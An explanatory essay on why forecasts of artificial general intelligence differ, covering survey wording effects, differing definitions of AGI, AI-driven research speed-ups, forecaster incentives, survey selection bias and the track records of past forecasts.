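Grace and her colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, but that could explain so large a gap only if researchers thought a major disruption quite likely. The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before people dated the end of all occupations, they dated the end of four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to go.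 Having just pictured a job that seemed so hard to automate, they probably thought of more obstacles. "Every task" includes that job's tasks too, but people can easily read the phrase without picturing them.

If that is right, we still can't say which answer is better. Researchers in the survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 years to go, much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. But a person's own area is also easier to picture as finished than all human work, and the method assumes that the last part of the distance is no harder than the rest.

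### Asking for a year or for a probability

A smaller difference comes from how the question is asked. In 2023, half the respondents received three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach each. The other half received fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and estimated the probability by each date. Someone with settled beliefs would give the same forecast either way, but for machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away among those who gave years and 34 among those who gave probabilities.

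AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same pattern from 2016 among both AI experts and ordinary people recruited through Mechanical Turk, so the effect isn't specific to AI researchers. AI Impacts had not seen it elsewhere and doesn't know which form of the question gives more reliable answers. The published date of 2047 combines answers to both forms, so it falls between the dates that the two wordings produced.

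Each person in the survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and her colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, then took the mean of the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that both steps need judgement. The choice between a mean and a median alone can matter a good deal. If three researchers give a 5%, 20% and 95% chance of human-level AI by 2040, the mean is 40% and the median is 20%. Using the mean lets one very confident person pull the group's date forward.

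Adamczewski also pools the answers to the questions about tasks and occupations. This is a sensible way to avoid picking the more convenient answer, but if one question was confusing, the pooled estimate is partly based on mistaken answers. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, a forum post, draws on Adamczewski's analysis and offers a bet to anyone with much shorter timelines than the median expert.

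There is another reason to doubt that researchers calculated these dates carefully. Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. The contrast is even stronger over the period from 2016 to 2023, when 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey moved later while the date for all tasks moved 14 years earlier. The date for all tasks can move earlier even if the dates for listed tasks move later, because the last task machines learn to do may not be on the list. But it's very unlikely that researchers worked out the date for all tasks from the dates for individual ones. More likely they had a general impression of how fast the field was moving, and that impression changed.

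### What the current forecasts are forecasts of

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when general AI will arrive. The one with the earlier forecast date is about "weakly general" AI. It requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT and learn an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in under 100 hours of play. In late July 2026 the forecasters' median was August 2028. Language models have been very good at SAT mathematics for years, but the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and the usual models, which are trained on a large part of the internet, probably exceed that limit. The date therefore depends partly on whether anyone chooses to build a system that satisfies the rules.

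The other question is about the "first general AI system", which must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound and direct a robot that assembles a complicated model car. The median forecast was October 2032. The medians for the two questions are four years apart, so the date quoted as the forecast for AGI depends on which question is used.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), whose experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked when AI would outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, a much stricter standard than that of either Metaculus question. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records at predicting things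 like elections and wars.

Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability for that was 80%. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

as the chance of AGI by 2050. Their overall median would be later than 2050, even though the headline figure is 2050.

The 80% is also, strictly, a prediction that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a question of this type in 2025. It had described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks, and had reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance. A critic who writes as titotal pointed out that the experts had answered a different question. The Institute's *Introducing LEAP* now states, in the original wording, that the average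 expert expects 23% of the panel to say that this scenario is the closest match. This differs from a 23% chance, because an expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario is also sure that most of the panel won't.

Individual forecasters choose their own standards for AGI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

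| Who | What has to happen | Condition | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters | One system passes four specified tests | – | 2028 |
| Metaculus forecasters | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | – | 2032 |
| Alexander | AI is intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | – | 2034 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
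| Superforecasters | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel experts | The same | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | – | 2098 |

The dates mostly get later as the standard rises, as we would expect if definitions caused much of the spread. But a different group answered almost every question, at different times, so we can't tell from the table how much of the spread comes from definitions. The 2024 survey is also dated, because its respondents had not yet seen the reasoning models and coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

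Some forecasts are about when AI will be able to do a job, and others are about when it will be widely used to do it. Alexander's median date for AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only an even chance that it will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of that point. Adding his two medians puts widespread use at about 2044, so an economist who says "the 2040s" and means use may not disagree with him.

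Researchers disagree even about whether AGI already exists. The Romanian site Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. Of the respondents, 22% said that AGI already exists and 24% expected it within two years, while 52% thought that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small and the results may not hold for researchers in general. Still, people who look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI exists mostly disagree about the meaning of "wide range" and "well-trained".

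### When everyone answers the same question

Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, because experts can be very far apart even when they agree on exactly what has to happen and by when. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions a question from the Institute's panel about whether AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems in mathematics, one of which a mathematician has already solved. There is little room for argument about what counts as a solution, but a quarter of the experts gave a chance of 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less.

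Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development. If human-level AI is 20 years away at the present pace, doubling that pace from now on would cut the wait to 10 years.

| Pace of progress from now on | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20 |
| Twice as fast | 10 |
| Three times as fast | 6.7 |
| 20% faster each year than the year before | about 8.4 |

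Even the steady gain in the last row, which involves no explosion, cuts the wait by more than half. Two forecasters could agree about the remaining distance and the present rate and still give dates more than a decade apart.

Researchers disagree about which row is most likely. In the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the median respondent saw about an even chance that, once AI does nearly all research, technological progress will become more than ten times faster within five years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of a milder speed-up, in which the progress of 2018 to 2024 would fit into two years. Experts in AI forecasting gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% if AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, so part of the disagreement is about how soon AI will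 reach that stage.

By late 2026 there was some direct evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. It also cites Anthropic's estimate that AI at least collaborates in more than 90% of the company's AI research and development. But collaborating is a low bar, and Anthropic put the share of the work that Claude "leads" at 26% in August.

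Even a very large share of the work need not mean a large gain in speed. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast as before, and nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If agents speed up the tasks that take 90% of research time (p) by a factor of 10 (s), research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. But if half of the calendar time is spent waiting for large experiments to finish, p can't exceed 50%, and the overall speed-up stays below 2 however fast the agents work. METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing AI very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years fits that limit quite well, but it could also reflect an early stage of a much larger speed-up. Alexander calls this bottleneck one of the biggest blank spots in his model, because nobody has seen what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power to test its ideas.

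Reacting to METR's report, Ajeya Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, while a sceptic complained that the report was missing too much, according to Mother Jones. Cotra also asked for far more concrete evidence, so the two partly agreed about what was wrong. When a company withholds the most informative data, people have to rely on their earlier beliefs, and publishing a report does little to reduce their disagreement.

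### Trends against base rates

Forecasters also differ in how far they trust a trend. In the earlier example of mixing a model with an outside view, changing the weight on the model moved the chance of human-level AI by a given date from 31% to 73%. So two people who agree on every chart and historical case could still have median forecasts on opposite sides of that date.

Alexander's dates show this within one person's forecast. He gets his early dates from METR's time horizons and expects self-improvement to bring them forward. Most of the probability he gives to dates after 2045 comes from the possibility that he is fundamentally wrong and that people who treat AI as an ordinary technology are right. He also lists specific reasons for delay, such as a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 or a failure to solve continual learning. These reasons are part of the argument from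 trends.

Superforecasters and AI experts seem to disagree more among themselves than with each other. In the pilot study, the superforecasters were less than half as likely as the experts to expect a dramatic speed-up, as we might expect if superforecasters rely more on base rates and experts more on trends. But the superforecasters' median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts', which doesn't fit that explanation.

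### Do people believe what suits them?

Critics often suggest that early dates for AGI come from people who benefit from them. A company that seems close to AGI can raise more money, and a researcher who warns of imminent danger gets more attention. Sceptics have incentives too. An academic may prefer to think that language models will soon fail if those models have displaced the academic's own methods. It is better to treat the influence of incentives as a hypothesis than as a reason to dismiss anybody.

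Insiders give earlier dates than other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Müller and Bostrom found a milder difference in an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which they used to ask when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do most human professions. People who had attended conferences on AGI gave the earliest date, 2040, while the field's most cited researchers gave 2050. In Armstrong's corrected figures for older predictions, people working on general intelligence also gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

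Insiders' earlier forecasts have at least three possible causes. Insiders may skew their forecasts to suit their interests. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to take a job building it. Or insiders may know more, since they see new models months before anyone else. All three would produce earlier dates, so we can't identify the cause from the dates alone, but checking the forecasts' accuracy can help. If self-interest were the main cause, insiders' forecasts should turn out too early by more than outsiders' forecasts turn out too late.

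Selection affects the surveys as well. The AI Impacts survey of 2024 went to 19,874 email addresses, and only about 10% of the recipients replied. Suppose half of those who replied expected human-level AI by 2042, but only 40% of the others did. The true share would then be

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 40% = 41%

Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates in 2023, which is reassuring about traits such as country and seniority. But people who find AGI exciting may still have been more likely to respond, which would make the median date some years earlier. Portfolio notes that staff at the leading companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. That would make the dates later. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Upbringing or training may matter too. In three consecutive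 surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected machines to master all tasks significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

The most alarmed forecasters are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Mother Jones describes them as a small world, and two of the three people whose warnings it quotes first, Cotra and Paul Christiano, are married. This doesn't make them wrong, but their warnings, like the forecasts of the founders of AI, should count for less than the same number from strangers, because they read the same reports and talk to one another.

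### How recent forecasts have fared

The best test of the incentive hypothesis so far is Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Of the groups he looked at, mainly the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. It would have been fairly accurate to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take between six and 18.

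Company leaders' forecasts were too early, as self-interest would lead us to expect, but outsiders with much less at stake made the larger error. That is some evidence against the view that the leaders are only promoting their companies. Todd is not a neutral judge, since he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he does rate his own figures for the end of 2026 as too slow. Eighteen months in the middle of a boom is also a short test that favours the most optimistic forecasters. The same rule of thumb would have worked badly for driverless cars.

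Other results also suggest that forecasters underestimate AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's estimate of 2050 comes from the same experts, so it may also be too late.

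Other forecasts expected progress too soon. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, at least on the quantities that could be measured. By 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys had also moved most of their 2016 dates for specific tasks later, in some cases because machines still couldn't do a physical task by the predicted date.

People who predicted benchmark results correctly have earned some extra trust in their AGI forecasts, but their record is limited evidence because a forecast of AGI also requires a view about how benchmark scores relate to everything else people do. No benchmark result tests that view directly.

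A small calculation makes the difference clear. Take three views and give each a one-third chance at the start. On the fast view, benchmarks rise quickly and AGI comes soon. On the slow view, benchmarks rise slowly and AGI comes late. On the gap view, benchmarks rise quickly but AGI comes late anyway, because the tests leave out something important. Say that the scores we have actually seen had a 60% chance of occurring under the fast and gap views, and 20% under the slow view. Updating on them gives

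| View | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 33% | 43% |
| Gap | 33% | 43% |
| Slow | 33% | 14% |

The slow view has lost more than half of its support. Yet the chance of AGI coming soon has risen by only ten percentage points, because the gap view gained as much as the fast view. Someone who had never considered the gap view would have gone from 50% to 75% on the same evidence. Further benchmark records would not help decide between the fast view and the gap view. Measurements of ordinary work might help, such as OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its agents complete without help. If the gap view is right, these should stay well behind the benchmarks for years.
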